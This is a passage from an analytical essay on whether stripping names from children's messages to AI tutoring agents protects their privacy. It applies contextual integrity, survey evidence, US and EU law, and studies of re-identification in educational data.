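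CI allows a school to depart from a norm if the new practice serves education better, so the size of the benefit matters. MacCarthy, who was also a vice president at a software industry association, cites a Tennessee school district where graduation rates rose by more than 8 percentage points after it began using IBM's prediction software. The figure comes from IBM, and MacCarthy doesn't compare the district with similar ones that didn't use the software. Jones (2022), in *The Datafied Student*, cites a review of 252 papers on learning analytics, which means analysing student data to improve teaching. Only 9% of the papers presented evidence that students learned more. Jones adds that university students are mostly unaware of these techniques and can't opt out of the systems that collect the data, because their instructors choose the tools.

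### Commercial norms in a lesson

In *Learner Privacy in MOOCs and Virtual Education*, legal scholar Elana Zeide and Nissenbaum (2018) discuss companies that teach people directly, such as providers of massive open online courses (MOOCs) and similar services. Schools used to be fairly closed environments for information, because physical limits, custom and regulation kept it from travelling far. The online platforms automate teaching and collect as much data as they can. Because learners sign up directly rather than through a school, student privacy regulation doesn't apply, and the platforms can share this data without the learner's consent and without considering whether sharing serves education.

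Zeide and Nissenbaum object that these companies present themselves as educators while following the norms of a marketplace. Shops routinely record what customers look at in order to sell them more, but students whose teacher did the same would have reason to be careful about what they look at. They warn that learners may express themselves less freely and explore fewer ideas, that permanent records will raise the stakes and deepen existing inequalities, and that education will narrow to what companies can measure and employers will pay for. They derive these risks from the purposes of education, and evidence that MOOC students actually hold back would strengthen the argument.

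Zeide and Nissenbaum's argument applies most directly to the company that wants Lena's messages for product development. That company may both tutor her and run a software business. If the argument is right, the norms of teaching still govern what she types to the tutor when the company's developers want it.

Attitudes to commercial use may be shifting, however. In *On the Ethical Issues Posed by the Exploitation of Users' Data*, Cisel asked MOOC learners about platforms passing their performance records to recruiters, among other uses, and found that younger people were less resistant to the exploitation of their data. This could be an early sign of the drift that Diamantis predicts, in which a practice becomes the norm because people get used to it. But people may also become more cautious with age, and comparing age groups at a single point in time isn't enough to distinguish between these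 explanations.

### What students would let a tutor use

In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three public secondary schools in China. They asked the students which kinds of information an AI mathematics tutor may use and let them choose as many as they liked.

| Information | Students willing to share it |
|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% |
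| Types of frequent mistake | 73.0% |
| How long they stay stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

Li and colleagues interpret the pattern as a distinction between monitoring the learning and monitoring the learner. Most students (61.3%) still found help based on such data mostly or completely acceptable. When asked what a tutor should do if it could detect that they were stuck, 24.2% wanted help only on request, and 3.0% rejected proactive help entirely.

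Everything in the table except attention is clearly pedagogical content, which includes a student's pace and need for help. A filter that removes identifiers but keeps all pedagogical content would therefore pass on how long a student was stuck, although almost half of these students did not agree to share that even with the tutor. Version B of Lena's message, which includes "third time this month", is closer to what the students agreed to share because it reports a type of frequent mistake.

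The students answered a question about an imagined tutor, and Li and colleagues warn against generalising from boarding schools in one region of China. The question also specified no recipient other than the tutor and no conditions. A student who ticked "mistake types" was agreeing to share them for better help with mathematics, and might have answered differently if the recipient had been a placement agent or another company.

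*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, who rated short scenarios that differed in details such as the content, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Of these users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. They were users of a general chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of what a 12-year-old expects from a lesson, but it suggests that people don't regard text as harmless just because they typed it into a machine.

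### Who may pass it on

The closest evidence on passing student information from one person to the next comes from a survey about universities. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 451 Americans aged 18 to 26 who were at university or had recently left. Each of its 1,411 questions described one flow of information, such as a professor sharing a student's grades with a teaching assistant in confidence, and was answered by about 30 people.

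At least two-thirds of respondents approved 115 of the flows, and at least two-thirds rejected 300. The remaining 996, or 71%, had no two-thirds majority either way. MacCarthy compares privacy norms to native speakers' intuitions about their language, on which agreement is often extremely high. These results instead suggest a few firm norms and a great deal of disagreement. The lack of majorities is partly due to the questions, because some flows made no sense and respondents could answer that they didn't.

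In a result that bears directly on tutoring agents, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed that a teaching assistant may tell a professor about the attendance of a student who is doing badly, and more than two-thirds agreed that the professor may tell the head of department. But only 17% (about 5 of 30) agreed that the assistant may tell the head of department directly. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues found 59 such inconsistencies among the approved flows.

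The gap is too large to be due to chance, although some of the other 25 people may have thought the question odd without thinking the flow wrong. Respondents probably trusted the professor to decide whether the matter was serious enough to take further. A tutoring agent that automatically forwards every message makes no such decision. If this explanation is right, people's approval of each step in a chain of agents does not imply that they approve of the whole chain.

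*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) reports that families, too, explicitly wanted clear boundaries between AI agents. The paper considers a home with several agents, including a private tutor and a therapist, and proposes that each keep a separate memory and ask for consent in conversation before sharing anything with another. What a child tells the therapist would then stay with the therapist, as it would with a human one. Removing the child's name is not among the paper's four principles, perhaps because it would achieve little in a home where everyone knows whose messages they are.

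Parents are wary of what schools do with data, even for educational purposes. In a June 2025 poll reported by Education Week (2026), nearly 7 in 10 parents did not support schools using AI software to store and analyse grades, assessment data or other personal information. In *Hand in Hand*, a 2025 Center for Democracy & Technology report based partly on a survey of 1,018 American parents of pupils in grades 6 to 12, 56% of parents were concerned about schools predicting which students might drop out or be ready for college, and 66% about schools sharing grades, attendance and discipline records with immigration enforcement. Under a strict reading of the educational purpose norm, the difference should be much bigger, since predicting who will drop out helps schools teach and immigration enforcement has nothing to do with teaching. But the survey measured concern, and a parent can be concerned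 about a practice without thinking it wrong.

### Should a child have privacy from adults?

Most of the norms so far keep information inside education. They do not settle whether a child's own teachers and parents may read what she types, though MacCarthy's third norm supports letting parents read it. In the National Parents Union's *National Parent Poll* (2026), 83% wanted the law to require that chatbots let parents see their child's conversations, and 90% wanted parents to get an alert if a child asks about harmful or illegal behaviour. At least 73% must therefore have wanted both, so most of these parents did not see an alert as a substitute for reading the whole conversation. Many children might prefer that their parents not read these conversations. According to a newsletter from the Center for Democracy & Technology, 38% of students said they found it easier to talk to AI than to their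 parents.

*Privacy and Paternalism* (Creel and Dixit, 2022) sets out the disagreement behind these figures. On the protective view, responsible adults make decisions for a child because she can't yet make them for herself. Her parents may use the law to keep strangers from seeing her records, but she has no privacy from her parents or teachers, who may read her messages and diaries whenever they like. On this view, any risk of harm to her, however small, justifies this, because they have no duty to respect her privacy.

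The alternative view is that childhood is for becoming one's own person. A child develops by trying things out, and she can't do so freely if she knows that adults may read her experiments out of context and punish her for them. She also needs privacy to form friendships. Creel and Dixit draw on the philosopher Kay Mathiesen, who argues that trusting a child gives her a reason to become trustworthy, and that watching her can damage trust on both sides even if the adult finds nothing. On this view, adults may still intervene, but only for a significant reason, and constant background monitoring is wrong.

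The developmental view fits the norm about mistakes better, since a child practising fractions is trying something out. The protective view is stronger when a child has confided something dangerous. Creel and Dixit note that many adults hold a position in between and give more weight to autonomy as the child gets older. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI and learning at home, found little evidence about what happens when parents and children disagree over who can see what.

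### Gaggle and the choice of context

Creel and Dixit apply contextual integrity to Gaggle, a company that supplies schools with filtered email and messaging software and flags worrying content. In their example, a student messages a friend at 8 p.m. on a Saturday, and Gaggle flags the message as a possible sign of depression. Gaggle states in its privacy policy that it doesn't give student data to third parties without consent from a parent or the school, except in a "Possible Student Situation", which it may report to the police.

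Before digital messaging, a sad teenager could call a friend without an adult listening in. Gaggle's monitoring adds the company, and possibly the school, parents and police, as recipients. It also changes the transmission principle, because the friends no longer control whether their conversation stays between them. Creel and Dixit conclude that this monitoring violates the earlier norms, and that its defenders must show that it better serves values such as fairness and autonomy, or the goals of the context.

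They then raise a difficulty with their own analysis, which assumes that the context is friendship. Someone who holds the protective view could reply that the sender and recipient are first of all children, and that adults have always been entitled to supervise children. The conclusion depends on which context is chosen, so CI doesn't settle the dispute between the two views. Anyone applying it has to take a side when deciding which norms to start from.

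The same choice arises with a tutoring agent, with more candidates. Typing to an AI tutor resembles writing in an exercise book, which a teacher collects and reads. It also resembles talking to a private tutor, who might tell the parents about progress in fractions but would probably keep quiet about most other things. For a lonely pupil at home in the evening, it may be closest to talking to a friend. Some companies already treat these conversations like an exercise book. Class Companion's *How does the AI tutor work?*, a help page for teachers, says that they can always see a student's full conversation with the tutor and that the product complies with American student privacy law.

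Teachers interviewed for *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers set up classroom chatbots, preferred summaries and urgent alerts to reading everything. They wanted the option of opening a particular conversation when the software flagged a problem. One warned that parents might object to a teacher "watching what my kid's doing at all times."

Alerts can also harm students. Creel and Dixit report that monitoring software in Minneapolis sent administrators more than 1,300 alerts in September 2021, each with text from a student's messages or documents. Words such as "gay" could trigger an alert because they may indicate bullying, and as a result at least one student was outed to their parents. Creel and Dixit give no figures for students whom the alerts helped, so the example doesn't show whether monitoring did more good than harm.

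Monitoring now extends to students' conversations with AI. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* reports that the company's service recorded nearly 1.2 million conversations by about 117,000 students in 1,312 American school districts. The software flags conversations that may involve self-harm, bullying or violence.

### Bounded confidentiality

Shi and DiFranzo propose "bounded confidentiality" for educational agents, under which ordinary tutoring stays private unless the student chooses to involve an adult or there is credible danger. They argue that giving parents access to everything would subject students to surveillance when they ask for help, and that complete secrecy would leave a child in serious trouble without support.

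The proposal includes four levels of response. At the lowest, the system keeps minimal records. At the second, it can prepare a message to an adult for the student to review. At the third, a prompt encourages the adult to respond with care. At the highest, the agent refers the matter to a nearby person accountable for dealing with it. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, similarly recommends that children know who may receive their information and why, and that in most situations they have real control over whether it is shared. One of its examples is a system that asks for the child's consent before her chatbot passes information to her parent's.

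Lena's pills show how hard it is to draw the line. Nobody needs to know if they are vitamins, but an adult should hear about it today if they prevent seizures. The tutor can't tell which they are from her message, so the sensible response is to stay on a low rung of the ladder by asking her about it and suggesting that she tell a parent or the school nurse. Shi and DiFranzo present a framework, not a tested system, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. An agent that treats every mention of medication as credible danger would work much like Gaggle.

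Bounded confidentiality also conflicts with PII stripping. An agent that receives "I didn't take my pills today" from "[name]" at "[school]" can't alert anyone, because the message doesn't identify the student or her parents. Either the software must check for danger before it removes the name, or someone must be able to trace the message back to the student. In both cases a program reads everything a student writes, including what will stay private. What students write is therefore confidential only from people, and only under conditions they may not know about.

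### What American law requires

FERPA, the American law on education records, treats named and de-identified records differently. A school can release de-identified records without consent, to anybody and for any purpose. It must first remove all PII and reasonably determine that nobody could identify the student, taking into account earlier releases and other reasonably available information. The wrestler's remark from earlier should fail that test, and Lena's masked message may well pass.

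Schools normally need a parent's written consent to share named records, but Creel and Dixit describe an exception that covers most educational technology companies. A school may treat a company as a school official if it takes over work that staff used to do, is under the school's direct control in how it handles the records, and accepts the same limits on reusing and reselling them. The company can then receive names, birth dates and everything else it needs for that work.

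FERPA's purpose limit therefore applies only to identifiable information. MacCarthy quotes the Department of Education's position that schools may not disclose personal information from education records "for purposes unrelated to education." That would stop a school from giving the product-development company Lena's original message, but not Version A, which omits her name and school but still mentions the pills. The educational purpose norm as MacCarthy states it has no exception for data stripped of identifiers. It is also uncertain how far FERPA covers the data that online learning programs generate, and FERPA generally doesn't apply when Lena's parents sign her up for a tutor themselves.

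The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) fills part of that gap. It applies to commercial online services that are aimed at children under 13 or knowingly collect information from them, so it would cover a commercial tutor that 12-year-old Lena uses at home. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission amended the rule that implements COPPA, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's personal information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission said disclosing it to train or develop AI is not integral. A company must also have a written policy on how long it keeps the information, and can't keep it indefinitely.

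These rules come closer to a privacy norm in Nissenbaum's sense, because they distinguish between recipients and between purposes. ClassDojo, which offers online tutoring, has adopted similar terms. Its *AI Transparency Note* says that the company gets parental consent before any AI processes children's personal information. The provider that receives audio of the sessions may not use it for any other purpose or keep the transcripts for more than 30 days.

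Some evidence suggests that COPPA matched what parents wanted even before the amendment. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019) surveyed 195 parents of children under 13, but not the children themselves. The parents rated 1,056 information flows from internet-connected toys, some with COPPA's restrictions and some without. The restrictions broadly matched the parents' norms, and parents found it more acceptable for a toy's manufacturer to receive information than for an outside service provider to. The new consent requirement follows the same distinction.

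COPPA still depends on identifiers, but these include more than names. A remark counts as personal information if the company combines it with an identifier, such as a device number or cookie that can be used to recognise a user over time and across different services. COPPA therefore covers "I didn't take my pills today" when the company combines it with Lena's device number, but not if the company removes that number too. The Commission had proposed a formal exception that would let schools consent in place of parents, but left it out of the final rule because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA. The Commission's older guidance, which lets schools consent for educational purposes only, remained in place.

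### Personal for whom?

European law comes closest to making the rules depend on who receives the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about a person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymised data remain personal for whoever holds the key, because the key holder can reverse the process. This left open whether they are also personal for a recipient without the key.

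The EU's Court of Justice ruled on *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Board should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive comments. The case fell under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

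The Court decided three points that matter for student messages. First, a person's opinions necessarily relate to that person, so nobody has to examine their content or effect to establish the link. Second, pseudonymised data are not automatically personal for everyone, because a recipient may have no reasonable means of identifying the person. Third, however, when an organisation collects data, it must tell people who will receive it, and this duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. The Board could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

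By analogy, a European tutoring company that knows who Lena is would have to tell her family who receives her messages, or at least what kinds of recipient do, even if it first replaces her name with a code. An outside developer that receives the coded messages and can't identify her may have no duties under the GDPR.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the recipient-based test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026, arguing that the proposal went further than the judgment and would significantly narrow the definition. The change could take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to it.

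Each of these laws has its own point at which the remark about the pills stops being protected:

| Law | When the remark falls outside it |
|---|---|
| FERPA | A reasonable person in the school community could not tell whose it is |
| COPPA | The company has not combined it with an identifier, such as a name or device number |
| GDPR, after *EDPS v SRB* | The recipient has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify her |

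European law considers the recipient only to decide whether it can identify Lena. If neither a toy company nor a hospital can identify her, the law treats them the same, even though most people would think it matters which one receives a child's remark about her medicine.

### inBloom

A practice can also satisfy the law and still meet fierce resistance. Creel and Dixit give the example of inBloom, a nonprofit launched in 2011 to build a shared platform for American student data. Student records had been scattered among schools and software companies' separate databases. inBloom would pool them at state and national level, giving school officials and authorised companies access to far more of them. The platform complied with FERPA, but parents, activists and local school officials objected, and it closed in 2014.

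Creel and Dixit see inBloom as a violation of contextual integrity because it changed the transmission principle, making records that had stayed local available through one large database. The records still concerned students, many of the recipients were still school officials, and the same laws applied. According to Creel and Dixit, the objections concerned how inBloom would transmit and store the data.

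The backlash is good evidence that legal compliance was not enough for the people affected. It is weaker evidence that inBloom broke a legitimate norm, because someone afraid only of hackers would also have opposed a single large database, and CI isn't needed to explain that security worry. The case also doesn't show how parents would have reacted to a database without names, because inBloom's records included personally identifiable information.

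## How can a message without names break a privacy norm?

Contextual integrity offers an argument that a message can break a privacy norm even when it has no names in it:

1. A flow of information violates privacy when it breaches a legitimate privacy norm.
2. Such norms constrain five parameters together: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle.
3. PII stripping changes the information type and weakens the tie to the subject, but leaves the sender, recipient and transmission principle as they were.
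4. Some norms of education restrict pedagogical content by recipient or by transmission principle.

Therefore a message can still breach a privacy norm after its personal identifiers are removed. A single norm that a message can breach without identifiers would make this true, even if most such messages were harmless.

### Violations as breaches of norms

Premise 1 is CI's definition of a privacy violation, and anyone who defines privacy differently can reject it. Under FERPA's regulations, for example, only the release of PII counts as a disclosure. Someone who defines privacy this way could call the sale of children's nameless messages distasteful, or even wrong, without calling it a breach of privacy. The disagreement would be mostly about the word "privacy", so not much depends on this premise.

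Breaking a privacy norm violates someone's privacy only if the norm is legitimate. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call a norm legitimate if it supports the purposes and values of its context. They add that norms don't cover every possible information flow, so whether a particular flow is appropriate may have no definite answer. This could easily happen with tutoring agents, since some do jobs that no person in a school ever did.

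### Does it matter who receives a message?

Premise 2 rules out judging a flow by one parameter alone. In Nissenbaum's example, ten people who glance at a shopper's cart on ten different days each learn less about the shopper than one company that records the contents every time, although the groceries are the same. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that data brokers have defended their files for decades by pointing out that the records are public. Saying that the messages are de-identified is a similar defence, because it leaves out who receives them and on what terms.

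*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* surveyed ChatGPT users, and its results fit poorly with the premise that a message without names can break a privacy norm. Respondents found it more appropriate for someone to share their conversations if they had given informed consent, if the conversations were anonymous, or if personally identifiable information had been removed. Across the scenarios, the recipient, purpose and content had no detectable effect. These results suggest that people care whether identifiers are removed but hardly care who receives the conversations.

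However, every recipient in the scenarios was an outsider, such as a technology company, a hospital, an insurer or a university researcher. The researchers suggest that people may object to sharing whoever the recipient is. But the survey did not compare these outsiders with anyone the user had turned to for help, so it did not test the difference between Lena's hint agent and the product-development agent.

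An earlier survey did include insiders. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, asked 1,731 American adults to rate flows of information from household devices, such as a sleep monitor sending data to its owner's doctor. Ratings for sending data to an internet provider, an intelligence agency or a social media account differed significantly from ratings for sending it to the owner's immediate family in at least 98% of comparisons. For other devices in the home, the figure was 12%. Adding the condition that the information was anonymous changed ratings significantly in fewer than 10% of comparisons, whereas consent, notice or an emergency did so in at least 85%.

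These two surveys conflict less than they appear to. In the survey on household devices, only about 37 people answered each question and the significance test was strict, so it could have missed a small benefit from anonymity. The ChatGPT survey collected 9,000 ratings and was more likely to detect one. Removing names probably makes sharing somewhat more acceptable, while sending the information outside the household makes it much less acceptable. Neither survey asked about children or lessons, so they apply to a tutoring system only by analogy.

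### What stripping leaves unchanged

Both surveys treat anonymity as a transmission principle. If they are right, removing identifiers changes the transmission principle, and premise 3 is false as stated.

Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, instead keep "transmission principle" for social terms such as consent and add a sixth parameter, the "transmission property", for technical facts about a flow, such as encryption. Their example is the U.S. Census Bureau, which has to publish population figures for drawing electoral districts without making anyone identifiable. Before 2020 the Bureau swapped some people's details between records. For the 2020 census it switched to differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results. The five original parameters are the same for both methods, yet research at the Bureau showed that most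 Americans were re-identifiable from the published figures even after swapping. A full description of a flow therefore has to include the technique. For a tutoring system, that would mean stating which detector removed the names and how many it tends to miss.

Removing identifiers only adds a safeguard, whichever parameter it belongs to. If a student's message is sold to a toy company, the recipient is still a toy company rather than a teacher, and the message is still sold rather than shared in confidence. Premise 3 is true if it means that removing identifiers leaves the recipient and all the other terms of the flow unchanged. The exception is when the program that removes them runs on another company's servers, because that company becomes an additional recipient and an analyst has one more flow to check.

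Some privacy norms require only that the name be left out. In Zimmer's example, a doctor can comply by omitting the patient's name when discussing symptoms with colleagues. A message without names can break a norm only if that norm requires something more.

### Norms that apply without a name

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Norms that restrict pedagogical content by recipient are easy to find, but most of them concern students whom the recipient can identify. In the university survey by Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, a majority agreed that a professor may share a student's test result with a teaching assistant, but no majority approved of sharing it with other students. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), a paper on software that prevents data leaks, gives the example of a school that may send grades to a student's parents only with the student's written permission.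 Engelmann and Nissenbaum point to HIPAA, which specifies who may receive different kinds of health information and what they may do with it, but those restrictions also stop applying once a hospital has properly removed the identifiers.

None of these examples shows that a norm still applies after the name has been removed. A teacher who tells the class that "somebody added the denominators" has given pedagogical content to other students, and hardly anyone would object. If all educational norms worked this way, removing identifiers would satisfy them and the argument would fail.

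The norm of educational purpose is a better candidate, because MacCarthy states it without an exception for records without names. In *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (2025), a study of attitudes to AI in the classroom, one parent said that the information people can access about a child "should be strictly for their improvement." That limit on purpose applies whether or not the recipient knows the child's name. But this is only one parent's view, and the parent may have been thinking of named records.

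A duty of confidentiality may also remain after names are removed. If a human tutor crossed out the names in her session notes and sold the notes to a toy company, many of her pupils' parents would feel that she had betrayed their trust, even if nobody at the company could work out whose notes they were. They would probably mind more if the notes mentioned medicines than if they listed only mistakes in fractions. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with the sale in either case has good reason to reject premise 4.

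Even if human tutors have this duty, it isn't obvious that a program does too. Engelmann and Nissenbaum write that when people act in familiar roles, such as teacher or lawyer, the role's existing obligations can become part of the privacy norm. A tutoring agent has no such established obligations. But Lena types to it for the same reason she would talk to a human tutor, and the company that runs it advertises it as a tutor, so the company has little reason to object if people expect it to keep what they say confidential, as a tutor would.

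The argument is therefore fairly strong for private remarks and easier to dispute for messages that contain only teaching content. In both cases it depends on the assumption that a message without names still has a subject, the person the information is about. Without a subject, contextual integrity might not apply.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Lena's message shows the difference each parameter makes. Suppose the tutor passes it to the hint agent in confidence, and the agent deletes it after the lesson. An outside supplier runs the agent, so the message could be sold. Version A keeps her own words with the name and school masked, while version B contains only her mistake and how often she has made it.

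| What changes | Version B | Version A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Appropriate: the agent needs to know the mistake | The mistake is appropriate; the remark about the pills is not, because the agent doesn't need it |
| Recipient: product-development agent instead of hint agent | Probable breach: this agent does not teach Lena | Clear breach: people with no part in her education or care learn about a missed dose |
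| Transmission principle: sold instead of in confidence | Probable breach: the supplier pays for what she revealed to get help | Clear breach: the sale includes something she confided |
| Transmission principle: permanent record instead of this lesson | Breach if the record can affect how the school treats her later | Breach: the remark stays on file long after it could help anyone |

The words within each column never change. A program that looked only for names and schools would approve all eight flows.

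The sale and the new recipient in version B are probable violations rather than certain ones, because the norm of educational purpose may not apply to content without names. The household survey by Apthorpe and colleagues offers some indirect support for judging them violations. On a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), average ratings ranged from −1.51 to −1.24 for using information for advertising, depending on the recipient, and from −1.53 to −0.87 for storing it indefinitely. These were the only two conditions that made flows less acceptable on average than having no stated condition. Advertising isn't the same as selling data, but both make money from information that a device collected for another purpose.

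A permanent record can break a norm even if no new recipient gets the information at first. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on AI systems that remember earlier conversations, calls this "contextual migration", in which information that a system legitimately holds in one context moves into another with different norms. It argues that an assessment of privacy harm must therefore also cover what happens after collection. If the hint agent keeps Lena's mistake for three years and the placement agent then asks for it, a wrong answer in an exercise becomes evidence in a decision about her schooling. Long storage is common. Creel and Dixit report that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, studied 118 educational technology services in 2016, and that 78 of them kept data after students had graduated.

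Still, an isolated line in an archive can't affect Lena in her next mathematics class. Keeping Version B in a permanent record is a problem only if someone can eventually link the record to her.

Comparing the columns also shows that replacing version A with version B removes the remark about the pills in every row. This is an improvement, but it doesn't help when the recipient has no role in Lena's lessons. In that case, the designer has to change the recipient or get permission to share the message with it.

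### Names and violations come apart

The same mismatch appears when a message includes the student's name. Suppose Lena asks the tutor to tell the school nurse that she missed her pills. The nurse needs her name to help, and Lena has chosen both the recipient and the purpose. If the tutor sent the same sentence to the agent that recommends mathematics classes, that agent could judge her by her health, which is irrelevant to her work in mathematics.

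| | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Named | At Lena's request, the tutor tells the school nurse that she missed her pills | The tutor tells the placement agent that Lena missed her pills |
| Stripped | The hint agent receives version B for the current exercise | A company buys version A to develop products |

Whether a message contains a name is a poor guide to whether it should flow. A rule that blocks every message with a name and allows all others would stop the nurse from helping and permit the sale. Names still matter, because adding Lena's name to the version the company buys would make a bad flow worse.

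### When stripping is the fault

Removing the name would do harm in the nurse's case, and more harm when a child is in danger. Suppose another pupil, Sam, gives his name and then writes, "I'm scared to go home tonight," and a filter masks the name before forwarding the message to a tutor agent. Even if that agent recognises the danger, it can't tell an adult which child to look for.

SRPG might not even pass on his fear. If its output relied mainly on the reconstructed mathematics, SRPG would drop the whole sentence as what Guo and Li call "irrelevant conversational noise", and the tutor agent would receive an exercise with no sign that anything was wrong.

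Benthall and Cummings explain why CI might count this as a privacy violation. Society depends on rules that require information to flow as well as on rules that forbid it. On their reading, an arrangement that leaves patients unable to tell their doctors about their health violates privacy, as does a doctor who betrays a patient's confidence. A norm requiring information to flow in Sam's case would also have five parameters. The subject is a pupil, the sender is the tutor, and the recipient is a responsible adult who can reach him. The information type is a credible sign of danger and who is in danger, and the transmission principle is that the tutor must pass it on promptly. Stripping breaks this norm by removing the identity of the person in danger, which the tutor must pass on.

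Surveys support part of this. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* reports that parents generally accepted a toy collecting information to protect the child's safety. For the household devices, sending information in an emergency had a positive average rating for every recipient except intelligence agencies. These results show that people would *permit* such flows, but not that anyone has a duty to send the information.

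The duty comes more plausibly from the role of a teacher, who is expected to act when a child seems to be in danger. A program can't be held to account as a teacher can, so the duty would fall on the school or company that put the program in the teacher's place. If that school or company installs a filter that makes Sam impossible to find, it has failed in that duty, even though the filter worked as its developers intended.

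It is less clear whether this is a failure of *privacy*. Nissenbaum's 2019 definition concerns flows that an action or practice generates, but in Sam's case the necessary flow never happens. Her example of contagious disease shows that CI can favour passing information on against a patient's wishes, but it doesn't follow that every failure to pass it on violates the patient's privacy. Many people would instead call Sam's case a failure to protect a child. The stripped message is worse than the original under either description.

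The duty to alert an adult covers only credible danger, and only adults who can do something about it, so not every worrying sentence should be passed on with the child's name attached. The Minneapolis alerts, which outed at least one student, show what can happen when software applies the duty too broadly.

### When a breach is justified

Under contextual integrity (CI), breaching an entrenched norm counts against a new information flow, but the flow may still be justified. Suppose Lena practises at home, and the tutor starts sending her class teacher a weekly note by name: "Lena adds numerators and denominators; third time this month." A private tutor would normally keep such details between herself and the family, so the note breaches an entrenched norm. Whether it is still justified depends on three layers of evaluation: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values,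 and the purposes of education.

Lena may get help with a mistake she keeps making, but she loses some control over who knows about it. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of teachers' and students' views on classroom AI, students wanted to control who could see their data and to share it only when necessary. Teachers said they needed access to teach well, and feared that giving students control would make the system less useful. The benefit can affect what students accept. In the Chinese survey by Li and colleagues, students who expected a tutor's help to adapt to them were more likely to find the use of their learning data acceptable.

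The note is fairer because a teacher would also hear about pupils who are too shy to ask for help. Respecting Lena's autonomy requires telling her about the note. Some teachers in *Mind the Trust Gap* did not want to be fully open about data sharing, and the case for the note would be much weaker in their classrooms. The note also serves the purposes of education, because the teacher can correct a misunderstanding before it interferes with the next topic, as long as the mistake doesn't count towards Lena's marks. The note is acceptable under these conditions, but if teachers turned out never to act on such notes, the benefit would disappear and the old norm should stay in place.

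Suppose that the company that runs the tutor sells version A to a developer of educational products. The developer's best defence is that its purpose is educational, because it will use the messages to write better exercises so that later pupils learn more. Creel and Dixit observe that collecting educational data has so far been valuable mainly to researchers, including those who want to improve the products they sell. Lena might never use the new exercises, but she would bear the risk that somebody recognises her, and neither she nor her parents agreed to the sale.

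The sale could also make teaching worse if pupils who heard about it told the tutor less. Nobody has measured this effect for nameless messages, and it may be small. Version A fails even without this effect, because knowing that a pupil missed a dose of medicine doesn't help the developer design a fractions exercise. The developer could get the same educational benefit from version B. Its case would be much stronger with version B, a parent's consent and a ban on resale, though the developer would still need evidence that its exercises help pupils learn.

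## What can a recipient still learn about the student?

A recipient can learn something about Lena even from Version B of her message, "adds numerators and denominators; third time this month," and a company that receives thousands of such messages can try to infer more. It might identify a student, or it might conclude, without ever learning her name, that she probably has a learning disability, speaks another language at home or is having a bad week. The evidence on identification is better, partly because a guess at someone's name is easier to check than a guess at her mood.

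### Course records and log files

Harvard and MIT released the records of 476,532 students from 16 of their courses on edX, an online course platform. To comply with FERPA, they used k-anonymity with k = 5, blurring or deleting details so that each record should have looked the same as at least four others.

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) shows how this failed. The universities had checked each student's gender, year of birth, country and number of forum posts one course at a time, and had separately checked which combination of courses each student took. They never checked all these details together, and the full set made 7.1% of the students unique. Some records lacked a gender or birth year, which makes a match uncertain. Allowing for that, 1.9% of the students (9,125 people) were still unique.

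To identify the student behind a unique record, someone needs a second source that has the student's name and some of the same details. LinkedIn is one such source, because people list the courses they have passed. The researchers bought a month's subscription for about $120, looked for 135 students whose records were especially easy to match, and found three. All three had enrolled in a course and failed to complete it, which they might not want an employer to know. The researchers could not confirm the matches because an ethics board had told them not to contact the students, and they put their confidence at 90–95%.

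An outsider identified only three of 135 students. Classmates could identify more, because everyone enrolled in a course could see its forum. Any of the 20 students who had taken all 16 courses could count the forum posts, single out 120 others by their totals, and then look up their grades.

A tutoring system's logs can be more revealing than course records because they show when a student did each thing. In *The Third-Party Access Effect*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) studied an e-book reader that 752 pupils at a Japanese secondary school used for four months. Although the logs had codes in place of names, knowing four separate minutes in which a pupil had used the reader was enough to single out 91.3% of the pupils on average. Someone who sat next to a pupil, or followed her posts about homework, might know four such minutes.

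The 91.3% measures how many pupils are unique, not how many anyone has identified, and it assumes the observer knows that the pupil is in the data. The figure was much lower in larger datasets, levelling off below 60% for Duolingo learners and below 30% for users of an English exam practice app. Recording only the date of each event, instead of the minute, brought it close to zero in every dataset except a university class of 51. ITAS logs similar events under pseudonyms, but its class had five students, so an instructor who remembered one student's question would probably not need four time points to identify that student's log.

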